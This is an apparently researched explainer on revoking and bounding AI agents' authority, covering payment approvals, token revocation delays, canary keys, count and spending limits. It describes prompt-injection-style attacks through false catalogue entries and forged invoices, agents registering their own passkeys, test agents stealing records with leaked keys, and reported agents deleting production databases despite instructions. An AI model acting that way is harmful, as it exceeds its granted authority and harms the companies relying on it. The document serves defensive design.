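For a month-end batch, the EU regulation ties the authentication code to the total amount and the payees. Malta's central bank asked whether the code must cover every account number, since a file might contain thousands. The EBA answered in *Dynamic Linking for batch payments* that it must, and that adding, changing or deleting one account must invalidate the code. Read literally, the rule still lets an agent pay €1,000 to a supplier owed €4,000 and €4,000 to one owed €1,000, because the total and the payees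 haven't changed. A digest of the full list of payees and amounts would catch this, but removing one doubtful invoice from 90 would then require a new approval. The manager could instead sign 90 digests at once, one per payment, so that the payment service could hold back one payment and make the other 89.

If the invoice agent obtains an approval and the payment agent uses it, an approval record that names the invoice agent will not match. The current version of AP2 does not cover delegation between agents. The invoice agent could name the payment agent in the original request if it already knows which agent will pay. *SUDP* (2026) describes a protocol for using secrets without giving them to agents. An agent can only trigger an approved operation, and a separate custodian holds the credentials and performs the operation within limits that the user signed. This suits long chains of agents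 better because neither the payment nor the number of times it can run depends on which agent triggers it.

A digest can ensure that a 400-line script runs exactly as approved, but the manager who approves it may not know what it does. The script can also call other software whose behaviour changes after approval. *Matoi* (2026) gives the example of a customer-support operation that issues a refund and sends a notification. A configuration update then adds a data export without changing the operation's name.

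One answer is to approve the result instead of the code. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a system that compares an operation's changes with the approved outcome before making them permanent. On 12 business tasks, it let every correct run finish and rejected the wrong result in all 39 combinations of task and fault, each tried three times. However, someone had specified the right outcomes in advance, and the method works only if the system can still hold back the changes, so it can't recall a sent email. With a long contract, the manager can check the recipient and attachments quickly but must still read the text or trust a summary that could be wrong.

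### Whether a signature proves intent

Kodathala and colleagues checked ASU with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks across every possible sequence of protocol messages. Their proof that the manager approved the executed payment relies on three assumptions:

- The manager decides from the payment details and ignores the agent's explanation.
- Only the manager can register the first passkey for the account.
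- The page shows the same payment that it asks the phone to sign.

When they removed any one of these, Tamarin found an attack. Without the second, an agent can register its own passkey and approve its own payments. The third matters because a phone signs the value it receives without displaying it. A malicious page could show the €4,000 invoice while the phone signs an approval for something else. The signature would prove that the manager's passkey had signed that digest, but not that the manager had seen the payment.

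The AP2 specification overstates what its mandates and receipts can show when it says that, in a dispute, they can serve as "evidence as to what the user, and each role saw". The sample approval card shows a name that the seller chose, but the mandate identifies the seller by an ID, so two different sellers can look the same on the screen. AP2 also allows a trusted agent provider to sign with its own key instead of the user's, in which case the signature shows only that the provider reported the user's consent.

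A manager can still be deceived into signing a harmful action when the screen shows it accurately. Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight as high-risk in at least one type of deployment. They found no complete public AP2 deployment, so they demonstrated all eight on their own test system. False catalogue entries or tool results can lead the agent to prepare a harmful purchase that the user then validly signs, so an attacker often doesn't need to forge a mandate.

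People also approve actions that are visibly wrong. Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens. The best one quoted the user's original instruction, but participants still approved 7 of 40 requests that violated it in a way visible in the action itself, and 22 of 80 where the violation depended on earlier steps. Signing those requests would have tied each approval to the exact action, but the action would still have violated the user's instruction.

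If the lighting invoice was forged, the signed approval can show that the manager's passkey authorized a €4,000 payment to the thief's account. It could count against the manager in a dispute with the bank. Someone has to confirm that the account belongs to the supplier using a source other than the invoice, for instance by calling the supplier on a number the company already had on file.

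## Getting a revocation to every service that accepts the credential

At noon the manager discovers that a forged invoice has misled the agents, and deletes the payment agent's grant. The authorization server will issue no more tokens under that grant, but the payment agent already holds an access token that expires at 12:50. The token is self-contained, so the payment service checks its signature and contents without contacting the authorization server. The agent can therefore keep making payments for another 50 minutes. This period is the exposure window, the time between a revocation and the last moment at which a service still accepts the revoked authority.

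Microsoft's login system, Entra ID, has the same gap by default. Even after an administrator disables a compromised account and revokes its refresh tokens, an attacker who already holds an access token can keep using it for up to 90 minutes, according to *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) on Insinuator, the blog of the security firm ERNW.

### Checking with the authorization server

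The OAuth standard RFC 7009 defines a revocation endpoint, an address at the authorization server where an agent's software can request revocation of a token it no longer needs. This works well for an agent that has finished its job. A thief won't revoke a stolen token, so in an emergency an administrator normally has to use the authorization server's own controls. Either method notifies only the authorization server. As Insinuator points out, the revocation affects the payment service only if that service would have contacted the authorization server anyway.

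It has to do so if the token is opaque, meaning a random string with no readable contents. The payment service then sends the token to an introspection endpoint, defined in RFC 7662, to find out what it permits. For a revoked token the answer can be as short as this:

```json
{ "active": false }
```

A service can check self-contained tokens this way too. If the payment service checks at every request, the manager's revocation takes effect from the next payment.

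Introspection adds a round trip to every call. If 1,000 agents each make one call a second, the authorization server has to answer 1,000 checks a second, about 300 times as many requests as renewing five-minute tokens for the same agents would take. Entra ID doesn't offer introspection, and Microsoft gives these extra requests as the reason. A service can avoid most of the checks by storing each answer for 60 seconds, but it may then accept a revoked token for up to 60 seconds. The company must also decide whether payments should continue when the authorization server doesn't respond.

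### Status lists and pushed events

The authorization server can instead publish a signed list that every service downloads. The World Wide Web Consortium standardized one such format, Bitstring Status List, in 2025. The list is a long row of bits, and each credential contains the position of its bit. To revoke a credential, the issuer changes that bit from 0 to 1.

A list for 100,000 credentials takes 12,500 bytes before compression. If the payment service downloads it every ten seconds, a revocation arrives within about ten seconds, but the service downloads 108 megabytes a day. Hourly downloads would cut that to 300 kilobytes, but the service could accept a revoked credential for up to an hour. An IETF draft proposed a revocation list for OAuth tokens, but it expired without becoming a standard.

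A pushed event avoids both the constant checks and the repeated downloads. Under the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, the authorization server sends a signed message to subscribed services when something changes. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the types of message. Before signing, one that ends the manager's session might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
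  "aud": "https://payments.company.example",
  "iat": 1796472001,
  "jti": "event-771",
  "sub_id": { "format": "email", "email": "manager@company.example" },
  "events": {
    "https://schemas.openid.net/secevent/caep/event-type/session-revoked": {
      "event_timestamp": 1796472000
    }
  }
}
```

The payment service verifies the signature, stores the event and checks later requests against it. It can receive events as they happen or collect them by polling. This method needs little traffic because the authorization server sends a message only when something changes.

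However, this event identifies the manager but not the payment agent. A service that applied it literally would end the manager's own session and everything any agent was doing in the manager's name. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) used session events of this kind to cut off agents, and needed its own adapter to match each event to a particular delegation.

### Revoking everything, or removing the agent

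Other protocols carry direct instructions. Global Token Revocation, an IETF draft, lets a security tool or a company's login system send an authorization server a request to revoke all of a user's tokens and require a new login. The draft treats accepting a request and completing it as separate steps, and makes a notice of completion optional. But as Liu and colleagues point out, that notice covers only the authorization server's own work, so the payment service could still be accepting an old token when the notice arrives.

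With OpenID Provider Commands, a login provider can send a verifiable command such as "Unauthorize" directly to an application, which then ends a particular user's session. This works only if the application supports the protocol.

None of these steps removes the payment agent's registration, so it keeps its name, its keys and its trust relationships with other services. Someone who has stolen its keys may be able to get a new token under another grant. South therefore distinguishes revocation from de-provisioning, which permanently removes the agent's identity. Companies already automate de-provisioning for staff with SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management), a protocol for creating, updating and deleting accounts across many applications. An experimental extension adds an account type for agents, so a single SCIM `DELETE` request could start an agent's removal.

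The login provider then has to notify every connected service, because each may keep its own list of who has access. If a service misses the notice, the agent's old permissions can remain there and be used to regain access. Someone also has to take over or shut down whatever the agent owned, such as scheduled jobs and stored files.

Deleting the identity does not revoke tokens that have already been issued. A payment service that checks only signatures will accept the 12:50 token even if the agent's account was deleted at noon. The company therefore needs to revoke the tokens as well as delete the identity. South recommends removing the identity even when the company only suspects a compromise, but it seems better to revoke the tokens and disable the account first, since an administrator can reverse those steps if the suspicion is wrong.

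### Delays at large providers

Microsoft's continuous access evaluation (CAE) follows CAEP. According to Microsoft, when an administrator revokes a user's sessions, Entra ID sends an event to services such as Exchange Online. The next time an application presents the user's token, Exchange finds the event and refuses the token with a 401 error and a "claim challenge". This response signals the application to discard its stored token and return to Entra ID, which rechecks all its conditions and prompts the user to log in.

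Insinuator timed this by triggering each type of event three times and sending a request every ten seconds until the service refused. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon describes ten trials he ran for the security company Aikido, deleting a Google API key in each and then sending three to five requests a second. The table's delays for permission changes come from Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* and Microsoft's documentation.

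| What changed | Delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft account or session, at SharePoint or Teams | Mostly 10–40 seconds | Measured |
| The same, at Exchange | Often up to 5 minutes | Measured |
| The same, at Microsoft Graph | A few seconds to several minutes | Measured |
| Google API key | 8–23 minutes, median about 16 | Measured |
| Newer type of Gemini API key | About 1 minute | Measured |
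| Google service account key | About 5 seconds | Measured |
| Google Cloud access policy | Typically 2 minutes, possibly 7 or more | Documented |
| Microsoft access policy or group membership | Up to a day | Documented |

Microsoft's documentation allows up to 15 minutes for events to take effect, so all the measured times were within its limit. The slowest event was Microsoft's detection of a high-risk user, which often took 2–5 minutes even at the faster services because Entra ID first had to calculate a risk score. Services always blocked tokens from forbidden network locations immediately. They have a copy of the location policy and can check where each request comes from, so they don't have to wait for a message.

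The manager's company could easily overlook the last row of the table. If an administrator removes the manager from the group of payment approvers at 9:30, a service may not apply the change until the next day. Microsoft advises administrators who need an immediate change to revoke the user's sessions as well.

**Services without CAE.** Insinuator requested tokens for hundreds of Microsoft services. Of the 740 whose tokens it could read, only 33 (4.5%) supported CAE. Azure Storage and Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and keys, did not. At services without CAE, a revocation usually takes effect only when the token expires, although in an earlier test at Microsoft Graph, deleting or disabling an account sometimes stopped ordinary tokens too.

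An application also has to ask for CAE each time it requests a token, and some of Microsoft's own applications often don't. A thief with a stolen refresh token can request an ordinary access token, which CAE events can't revoke. If an administrator then revokes the refresh token, the thief can still use the access token for up to 90 minutes.

Because Microsoft relies on events to end access, it allows CAE tokens to last up to 28 hours. If the event doesn't arrive, or nothing triggers one, a stolen token could last about 19 times as long as a 90-minute token. Only seven of the 33 services in Insinuator's tests issued these longer tokens. An administrator can shorten them to 60–90 minutes by setting any sign-in frequency in the access policy.

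**Software identities.** An agent may run under its own account, which Microsoft calls a service principal, instead of a user's. In September, Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) reported that continuous access evaluation (CAE) can now end a disabled, deleted or high-risk service principal's access to Microsoft Graph within minutes. The software must have requested a CAE-capable token, and scope and licensing limits apply.

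A deleted Google API key stops working gradually because the deletion takes several minutes to spread through Google's servers. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests still succeeded in one of Leon's trials and 5% in another. Even at 5%, a thief sending five requests a second would get one through every four seconds on average. Success rates also varied by region. In the first minute of one trial, 82% of requests from a machine in the eastern United States succeeded, compared with 32% from one in Southeast Asia.

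Google nevertheless tells users on its deletion screen that a deleted key "can no longer be used to make API requests." Leon reported the delay to Google, which closed the report as "won't fix". Leon argues that Google could do better because its service account keys stop working in about five seconds. That is a fair point, though the two kinds of key may depend on quite different systems. Leon advises companies to assume a deleted key will work for 30 minutes and to watch for its use during that time.

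According to Amazon Web Services (AWS), a change there is also visible immediately to anyone who looks up the account's settings, but takes "several seconds or longer" to affect access decisions. Leon cites an earlier finding that an AWS key kept working for about four seconds after it was deleted, long enough for an attacker to create new credentials with it. Those credentials could keep working after the old key stopped.

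### When a revocation is complete

If an authorization server can report success while a service still accepts the credential, a company needs a better test of when a revocation is complete. Liu and colleagues divide revocation into six stages, which would be as follows for the payment agent.

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The authorization server has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | It has put a signed event in a durable queue |
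| C2 | A receiver has acknowledged the event |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored it |
| C4 | Every tool gateway has installed a rule to refuse the agent and returned a receipt |
| C5 | No forbidden payment has gone through any of those gateways during a set observation period |

They count a revocation as complete only if the authorization server has recorded it and every gateway has passed both C4 and C5:

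complete = C0 ∧ (C4 ∧ C5 at every gateway).

Stages C1 to C3 are useful signs of progress, but they can't establish that a revocation is complete. The proof uses two cases with identical records up to C3. In one, every gateway refuses the agent's calls. In the other, a receiver fails to pass the event to one gateway, which then lets a payment through. A system that has only these records must give the same answer in both cases. If it reports completion, it is wrong about the second case, and if it doesn't, it can't confirm the first. The company therefore needs evidence from the gateways and the payments themselves, or a guarantee, for example that gateways refuse every call unless they have recent confirmation of the agent's authority.

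**The Keycloak experiment.** The researchers tested such a failure on 16 servers in Amazon's cloud. Keycloak, an open-source login system, sent each revocation to two receivers, A and B, and each receiver was supposed to pass it to four tool gateways. The researchers logged a user out and then sent 225 tool calls through the eight gateways. Each call would create a file or a database row if a gateway allowed it, and separate checks of the files and the database showed which calls had taken effect.

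Under normal delivery, the gateways refused all 225 calls. The researchers then added a firewall rule that blocked only receiver B's messages to its own gateways. Receiver B still acknowledged and stored each revocation, but its four gateways let through 112 of the 225 calls (49.78%), and all 112 took effect. After the researchers removed the rule, the revocation reached the gateways, which again refused every call. The counts were the same in all 30 rounds and in another 30 on a second set of servers.

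The fault let through 112 calls because the researchers assigned calls to the gateways in turn, giving 28 to each of the four behind receiver B. If receiver B had controlled only one gateway, the same fault would have let through 28 calls. The experiment shows what happens when this handoff fails, but it doesn't estimate how often that happens in real systems.

Keycloak recorded the pushed event as delivered once receiver B acknowledged it, and the event left the queue. Polling therefore would not have repaired the failed push, although in a separate test a receiver that polled for its events got the revocation and its gateway refused every call. A backup route needs its own copy of the event, or the sender has to keep the event pending until the gateways return their receipts.

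The main experiment used a fixed list of calls, so the researchers also tested an agent that chose each call after seeing the previous result. The agent used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on ten file and database tasks. After the agent's first tool call, the researchers paused it, logged the user out and waited until both receivers had verified the event.

Under normal delivery, the agent made a total of 31 more calls across 17 of 20 runs. The gateways denied all of them, and nothing took effect. Under the fault, it made 344 more calls across 18 of 20 runs. The gateways allowed all of them, and 145 changed a file or the database. The difference is partly because the agent gave up after a refusal. The agent completed only four of 60 task runs, so a more capable one might have done more with the same access.

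**Checking for completion.** Liu and colleagues built a monitor that matches the gateways' receipts with records of what each call did. It reports a revocation as complete, partly enforced, uncertain for lack of evidence, or violated. A late receipt can't cancel a violation. If the payment agent sends $4,800 at 12:03 and its gateway confirms the revocation at 12:05, the result stays "violated".

They compared the monitor with simpler rules on eight cases, only one of which was complete. A rule that stopped at C3 wrongly reported completion in seven cases. A rule that waited for every gateway's receipt was wrong in five, including three in which the gateway had allowed a call or the call had taken effect. The monitor was right in all eight, but the researchers wrote the cases to match its definition of completion.

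The result covers only the gateways on the monitor's list and the calls made during the observation period. If a department has connected the payment agent through an unregistered gateway, the monitor can report completion while that gateway still lets payments through. A company would need an accurate list of its gateways to rely on the result. The company could hold the payment agent's new calls, or check each one with the authorization server, until every receipt arrives. Payments the bank has already accepted need a separate remedy.

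**Trade-offs in reliable delivery.** Liu and colleagues also simulated ten ways of sending revocations to 1,000 gateways. When an operator suppressed 20% of deliveries, pushed events alone and status lists each completed only 80% of deliveries. Checking every call with the issuer took 600 messages per gateway, and refusing calls when that check failed blocked a fifth of legitimate use.

Two approaches met all the researchers' targets. Polling a signed log every ten seconds took about six messages per gateway but let through about 51 calls per gateway after revocation. Pushing events and letting gateways recover missing ones from each other or from a log took eight messages and let through fewer than one call per gateway. At 50% suppression, the second approach needed 9.5 messages, above the researchers' limit of 8.1. A company might accept an extra message or two to stop 50 unauthorized payments.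 The simulations used simplified versions of each method, so real products could perform differently.

### Revoking access automatically

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the stolen Drift tokens 12 days after the first known misuse. Shortening a 23-minute propagation delay matters much less if nobody notices the theft for days. One way to notice sooner is to plant a fake credential, often called a canary, that legitimate users have no reason to use, and to revoke the access of anyone who tries it.

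In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested this in November with AI agents that tried to export records from a mock service. In one test on Google Cloud, an attacking client held a valid token and tried to log in to a decoy server. The decoy's alert led the service's gateway to revoke the client's access, and the gateway refused the client's next export within 303 milliseconds of the start of the decoy login. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. This was a single run in which one gateway recorded and enforced the revocation, so the result doesn't include the time it takes to send a revocation to other services.

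In another test, several agents attacked the service together, and three of them used a canary key. The gateway revoked each of the three when it first used the key, which was 39, 54 and 59 seconds after the service had shown it the bait. The gateway then refused 58 requests from those three without affecting the other agents.

Ghifiardi's system also revoked a legitimate agent by mistake. The agent's instructions contained the correct key, but it opened a debugging page, found what looked like a leaked key and used that instead. A person given a working key would have little reason to do this, so companies that use AI agents should expect more false alarms from canaries. The revocation lasted 15 minutes, which is sensible when the signal is uncertain. If the payment agent tried a planted key during a month-end batch, a 15-minute stop would give the manager time to investigate, whereas deleting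 the agent's identity could force someone to set it up again.

Canaries prevented no more thefts than ordinary security did. In 60 sessions with a small model, the agent stole records in all 20 sessions where the service leaked its real key. It stole none in the 20 sessions where Ghifiardi had removed the leak or in the 20 where a canary had replaced the real key. The canary also identified and cut off the attacker in 19 of its 20 sessions. Placement mattered too, since in an earlier trial an agent ignored the decoys because a real key was available. All these tests used one artificial service and small models.

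### How many organisations can cut off an agent

Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, a survey of security chiefs, found that on average 26% of organisations can revoke an agent's access in minutes and 5% can't identify or stop a rogue AI system at all. Among those with the most advanced identity controls, 50% can revoke access in minutes. Okta sells identity software, and the figures are the organisations' own assessments. A security chief who has deleted a Google API key might reasonably believe that access ended immediately.

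*AI agent governance has an off switch problem* (Zorz, 2026) reports a November survey of 214 leaders that the survey platform Gather ran for the company NewCore. Two in three could not cut off an agent in a single step. Most of the companies let an agent log in as the employee it works for, and most use three or more sign-in methods. To stop the payment agent, such a company might have to lock the manager out of several systems one by one.

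Many companies also lack a complete list of their agents. Most respondents in one group were confident that they could list every agent at their company, but six in ten of the confident ones had found an unapproved or unknown agent in the past year. Companies that gave every agent a named owner were almost three times as likely to be able to cut an agent off in a single step. NewCore's chief executive attributes this to recording the owner with the agent's identity, where one action can shut the agent down. The survey can't establish that cause, because companies that already manage identities well may be more likely both to name owners and to have a single-step cutoff.

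## How much an agent can do before a revocation takes hold

If the manager revokes the payment agent's grant at noon and its token works until 12:50, the possible damage depends on how fast the agent works. It could make 50 more payments at one a minute, or 3,000 at one a second. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) converts delays like this into numbers of operations and compares them with the number allowed by a credential that stops working after a fixed number of uses.

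### Four worst cases

Let *v* be the agent's speed in operations per second. Parakhin gives the maximum number of operations an agent can carry out after a revocation under each of four strategies.

| Strategy | How access ends | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate notice | The issuer sends out the revocation at once | *v* × network delay |
| Periodic checking | The agent's software asks the issuer at intervals | *v* × (network delay + check interval) |
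| Expiry | The token runs out | *v* × token lifetime |
| Count limit | The credential is good for *n* operations | *n* |

If a token lasts 60 seconds, a person who makes one request a second can make up to 60 requests after a revocation, while an agent that makes 100 a second can make up to 6,000. In Leon's trials, a deleted Google API key kept working for a median of about 16 minutes, long enough for about 96,000 requests at 100 requests a second.

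Claude Code allegedly deleted a developer's files at about 466 a second, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. Agents that stop to think before each call are much slower, but an agent can also write a script and run it.

### Why the count limit holds

South proposed limiting credentials by number of uses in 2025, as protection for when a revocation arrives late. Parakhin proves that the limit works whatever the agent's speed:

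1. The issuer gives the agent a credential good for *n* operations, and each operation uses one up.
2. The manager revokes the agent's authority after it has used *k* of them, so *n* − *k* remain.
3. Once those are gone, the agent must return to the issuer for a new credential.
4. The issuer has recorded the revocation and refuses.

The agent therefore carries out at most *n* − *k* operations after the revocation, which is never more than *n*. If the payment agent has a credential for ten payments and has made seven when the manager revokes it, it can make three more, however long that takes.

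The proof assumes that the issuer doesn't hand out the next credential early. Otherwise, an agent with three payments left and a fresh credential for ten could make 13. The proof also assumes that the agent can't tamper with the count. In Parakhin's simulation, the software around the agent keeps the count, which is enough if planted text has misled only the model. A thief who copied the credential to another machine could ignore that count, so the service that accepts the credential should keep its own. In *SAGA* (2025), a security system for communication between agents, for example, tokens carry an expiry time and a maximum number of requests, and the agent that receives a request checks both.

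Parakhin takes the idea from computer processors. Each core keeps its own copies of data from main memory, and when one core changes a value, the other cores' copies are out of date. A token is similarly a copy of a permission, and a revocation makes it out of date. Some processors let their cores work from old copies until a synchronisation point, when they must fetch current data. A count limit makes every *n*th operation such a point. The proof doesn't depend on this comparison.

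### What the simulations found

Parakhin simulated the four strategies in three situations, running each combination ten times. The simulations measure time in ticks, which can stand for any length of time.

| Setting | Fast agent | Banking chain | Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Operations per agent per tick | 100 | 0.5 on average | 0.7 on average, rising to 12 in a burst |
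| Network delay | 5 ticks | 10 ticks | 10 ticks |
| Check interval | 23 ticks | 40 ticks | 10 ticks |
| Token lifetime | 60 ticks | 120 ticks | 3,000 ticks |
| Count limit | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| Revocation | Tick 0 | Tick 100 | Automatic, after the burst starts at tick 50 |

The next table gives the mean number of unauthorised operations.

| Strategy | Fast agent | Banking chain | Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
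| Immediate notice | 500 | 14.9 | 108.0 |
| Periodic checking | 2,400 | 35.3 | 10.8 |
| Expiry | 6,000 | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
| Count limit | 50 | 32.3 | 16.0 |

For the fast agent, the count limit cut unauthorised operations to 1/120 of the number under expiry. But the agent acts exactly 100 times per tick, so the simulation mostly repeats the formulas. Parakhin's prediction for checking, 100 × (1 + 23) = 2,400, assumes a network delay of one tick, but the delay in the settings is five. A five-tick delay would make the worst case 2,800, so the result is within the bound but doesn't match it exactly.

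The ranking also depends on the chosen delays. Immediate notice allows fewer operations than a count limit whenever *v* × network delay is less than *n*. For an agent making 100 requests a second and a limit of 50, the notice would have to take effect in under half a second. Google's service account keys stopped working in about five seconds, so an agent using them at that rate could perform 500 operations, the same number as in the simulation.

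In the banking chain, an attacker takes over a payment agent, and the revocation has to reach three levels of delegation. Immediate notice did best, and the count limit did slightly worse than expiry. The count limit's results also varied the most between runs, with a standard deviation of 13.0 operations compared with about 3 for the others.

The settings explain most of this. The averages are consistent with three affected agents, each acting on half of the ticks. When the revocation came at tick 100, their 120-tick tokens had 20 ticks left, enough for about 30 operations in total. Each agent had also used about 50 of its 60 permitted operations, leaving about 10 each, or 30 in total. The two limits are nearly the same because 60 operations take about 120 ticks at this speed. If the revocation had come just after the agents received their credentials, either limit could have allowed about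 180 operations.

In the anomaly scenario, one agent suddenly speeds up, and a monitor notices and revokes its access. Periodic checking did best because the next check happened to come within about two ticks. With checks every ten ticks, the average wait would be five ticks, or 60 operations at the agent's burst speed. Parakhin's results also include delays of 10.0 ticks for immediate notice and 1.9 ticks for periodic checking.

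The count limit allowed only 16 operations because the agent had already used about 84 of its 100. With a fresh credential it could have carried out 100, close to the 108 under immediate notice. The expiry figure is too low because the simulation stopped at tick 300, when the 3,000-tick token still had most of its life left. If nobody had intervened, the agent could have carried out over 35,000 operations before the token expired.

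Parakhin's paper shows that long-lived tokens are dangerous for fast agents, but in the banking case expiry did about as well as counting. Tallam goes too far in citing the paper as formal proof that expiry fails at agent speeds and in calling time-based revocation "architecturally wrong" for autonomous agents.

### Choosing the count

A lower count limits the damage but sends the agent back to the issuer more often. Parakhin calculates the overhead as

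overhead = renewal time ÷ *n*.

With a renewal time of one tick, 2% of operations need a renewal under a limit of 50 operations, and 10% need one under a limit of 10. The share of time lost can be much greater. Suppose an agent takes 10 milliseconds per operation and each renewal takes 100 milliseconds. With a limit of 50, the agent works for 500 milliseconds and then waits for 100, so it spends a sixth of its time waiting. With a limit of 10, it spends half its time waiting.

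Frequent credential renewal adds little to the running time of slower agents. *SAGA* models the overhead of *m* requests as the time for one trip to the issuer, including about 7 milliseconds of cryptography, multiplied by the number of trips, which is *m* ÷ quota, rounded up. A hundred requests with a quota of ten therefore need ten trips. In tests with that quota and computers on three continents, the system added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took between 28 seconds and six minutes, or less than 0.6%. The language models took up nearly all of the time. An invoice agent that spends several seconds on each payment could renew its credential every ten payments, or even every payment, with little effect on its speed.

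A count limit needs an expiry time as well. A thief who steals a credential with ten unused payments could otherwise wait a year and then make them. With both limits, the worst case is

operations after revocation ≤ min(*n*, *v* × token lifetime).

For a limit of 50 and a lifetime of one hour, this gives:

| Agent's speed | Expiry alone | Count alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation every 10 minutes | 6 | 50 | 6 |
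| One a second | 3,600 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 a second | 360,000 | 50 | 50 |

Immediate notice of a revocation can reduce these numbers further, but the limit it provides depends on the notice arriving. When Liu and colleagues blocked the last step of delivery, four gateways let through 112 calls after the revocation. A credential limited to ten calls would have capped the total at ten if the gateways had shared one count, or at 40 if each had kept its own.

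### Sharing a limit between agents

Parakhin's bound applies to each credential separately. If the invoice agent creates ten helpers and gives each a credential for 50 operations, together they can carry out 500 after a revocation. A smaller limit for each helper doesn't solve this by itself. In an example from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, an agent that may buy one item delegates to two others, each limited to one item, and they buy two.

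One solution is to deduct whatever a parent agent gives a child from the parent's own budget. In *Concordat* (2026), a programming system for agents, a parent with 50 operations that gives 20 to a child keeps 30. An early version accepted negative amounts, so the same parent could "give" a child −20 operations and end up with 70. The developers have since fixed this.

*AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, also reserves a child agent's limit out of its parent's remaining budget and subtracts whatever the child spends from the parent's budget. The whole group therefore can't spend more than the top agent's limit. Dividing the budget lets each agent work without constantly checking a shared counter, but one child may run out while another has plenty left.

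### Spending limits

A limit of ten payments could still let through ten payments of $200,000. The company can limit the damage more directly by giving the agents a budget in dollars. As with a single shared payment, the system must check and reserve each amount in one step. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that spending stays within a budget *B* if every reservation preserves this condition:

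reserved + spent ≤ *B*.

If two payment agents share a $20,000 budget and each tries to pay $12,000, reserving money for the first payment leaves $8,000, so the system refuses the second payment. Without reservations, both payments could go through.

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested this kind of mistake with agents that spend money on calls to language models. Parallel agents exceeded the budget in all 30 runs when they used a counter without a lock, and in none of the 30 runs with a properly locked counter. Khan also collected 63 reports of real budget overruns from 21 agent software projects. The reports come from public bug trackers, so they show that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

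The cost of a model call is hard to reserve because nobody knows it until the call finishes. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a framework for limiting agents' resources, checks spending between actions, so a single call can overrun the limit. Khan's software avoids this by reserving a cautious estimate, but by default it reserves four to six times the actual cost. Payments are easier to reserve because the amount is known in advance.

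Lost replies can cause agents to exceed their budget even when the arithmetic is right. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes two agents that are each allowed one payment. One agent pays. The other sends its payment but gets no reply, so the system assumes that the payment failed and returns the unused allowance. The first agent uses that allowance to make a second payment, and then the missing payment goes through, so the agents have made three payments when they were allowed two.

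Zhu and Wang's remedy is to keep an uncertain payment charged to the budget until the service provides proof of what happened. A timeout alone never releases the money. This can leave part of a budget unusable for a long time, but for payments that seems better than overspending.

A budget limits spending after a revocation only if it isn't refilled. If the payment agent's $20,000 limit resets automatically at midnight, a revoked agent could get another $20,000, so the issuer has to check that the grant is still valid before each reset. Separate tasks create a similar gap, because an agent that can start five tasks with $20,000 each can spend $100,000. *Access Control for Agentic AI* therefore recommends a second, rolling limit for each principal that covers all their tasks.

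### The most harmful operations

A count limit treats every operation alike, and Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could choose the *n* most harmful ones. Sometimes a single operation is enough to cause serious harm. To illustrate the danger of slow revocation, Parakhin cites the coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a production database in July 2025. But according to *Bounded Loops* (2026), the agent had acknowledged an instruction not to touch production, and nothing in the software enforced it. A limit of 50 operations would not have prevented the deletion. In April, Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (2026) reported a later case in which an agent running in Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds.

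One improvement is to count dangerous actions more heavily towards the agent's limit. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a proposal for governing military AI agents, gives each action a score from 0 to 1 for how irreversible it is. When the total reaches a set limit, the agent must pause until a person authorizes it again. With a limit of 3, for example, the manager's company could score reading an invoice at 0, editing a draft at 0.1 and making a payment at 1. The agent could then read any number of invoices but would have to pause after 30 edits or three payments.

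*Bounded Agents* (2026) sets separate ceilings for irreversible effects, the total reach of an agent's actions, the sensitivity of its data and three other quantities, so that an agent can't use a large allowance for harmless work on a few dangerous actions. Even a budget of one action is unsafe if that action can delete a database. *Access Control for Agentic AI* requires a person's fresh approval for every irreversible action, which suits such cases better.

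Reading is also hard to limit by counting requests, because a single request might export the bank details of every supplier. The company should limit the number of records instead. Even then, Parakhin points out, an agent that has read 50 records still has their contents after a revocation. If it holds the suppliers' bank details in its working memory, it can pass them on through any tool it is still allowed to use.

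## Deciding which downstream agents lose authority

When the manager revokes the invoice agent's authority, the company must decide what happens to the agents below it. The payment agent may have received its authority from the invoice agent alone, or another agent may have authorized it too. Revoking the authority of every agent below the invoice agent is only one possible policy. Database designers faced the same choice fifty years ago, when they began letting users pass permissions to one another.

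### Revocation in databases

*An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes the permission rules for System R, an IBM research database. The creator of a table could let other users read or change it, and could also let them pass that permission on. Revoking a grant left everyone with the permissions they would have had if the grant had never been made.

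Suppose the finance director creates a table of suppliers and lets the controller edit it. Everyone who receives the permission may pass it on.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:20 | The controller lets the manager edit the table |
| 9:25 | The manager lets a clerk edit it |
| 9:30 | The director also lets the manager edit it |
| 9:35 | The controller revokes the manager's permission |

The manager can still edit the table because of the director's 9:30 grant. The clerk can't, because without the controller's grant the manager would have had nothing to pass on at 9:25. System R finds the earliest grant that the manager still holds and cancels everything the manager granted before then. It repeats the process for each person who loses a grant.

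The grant times also prevent two users from preserving each other's permissions after the original grant is revoked. Suppose instead that the director authorizes the manager at 9:00, the manager authorizes the clerk at 9:10, and the clerk authorizes the manager at 9:20. If the director then revokes the manager's permission, a rule that required only a grant from another source would let both keep their access, because the manager still has the clerk's grant. Under System R's rule, the 9:10 grant to the clerk ends because the manager's earliest remaining grant dates from 9:20. The clerk then has no permission left to give, so the grant back to the manager ends too.

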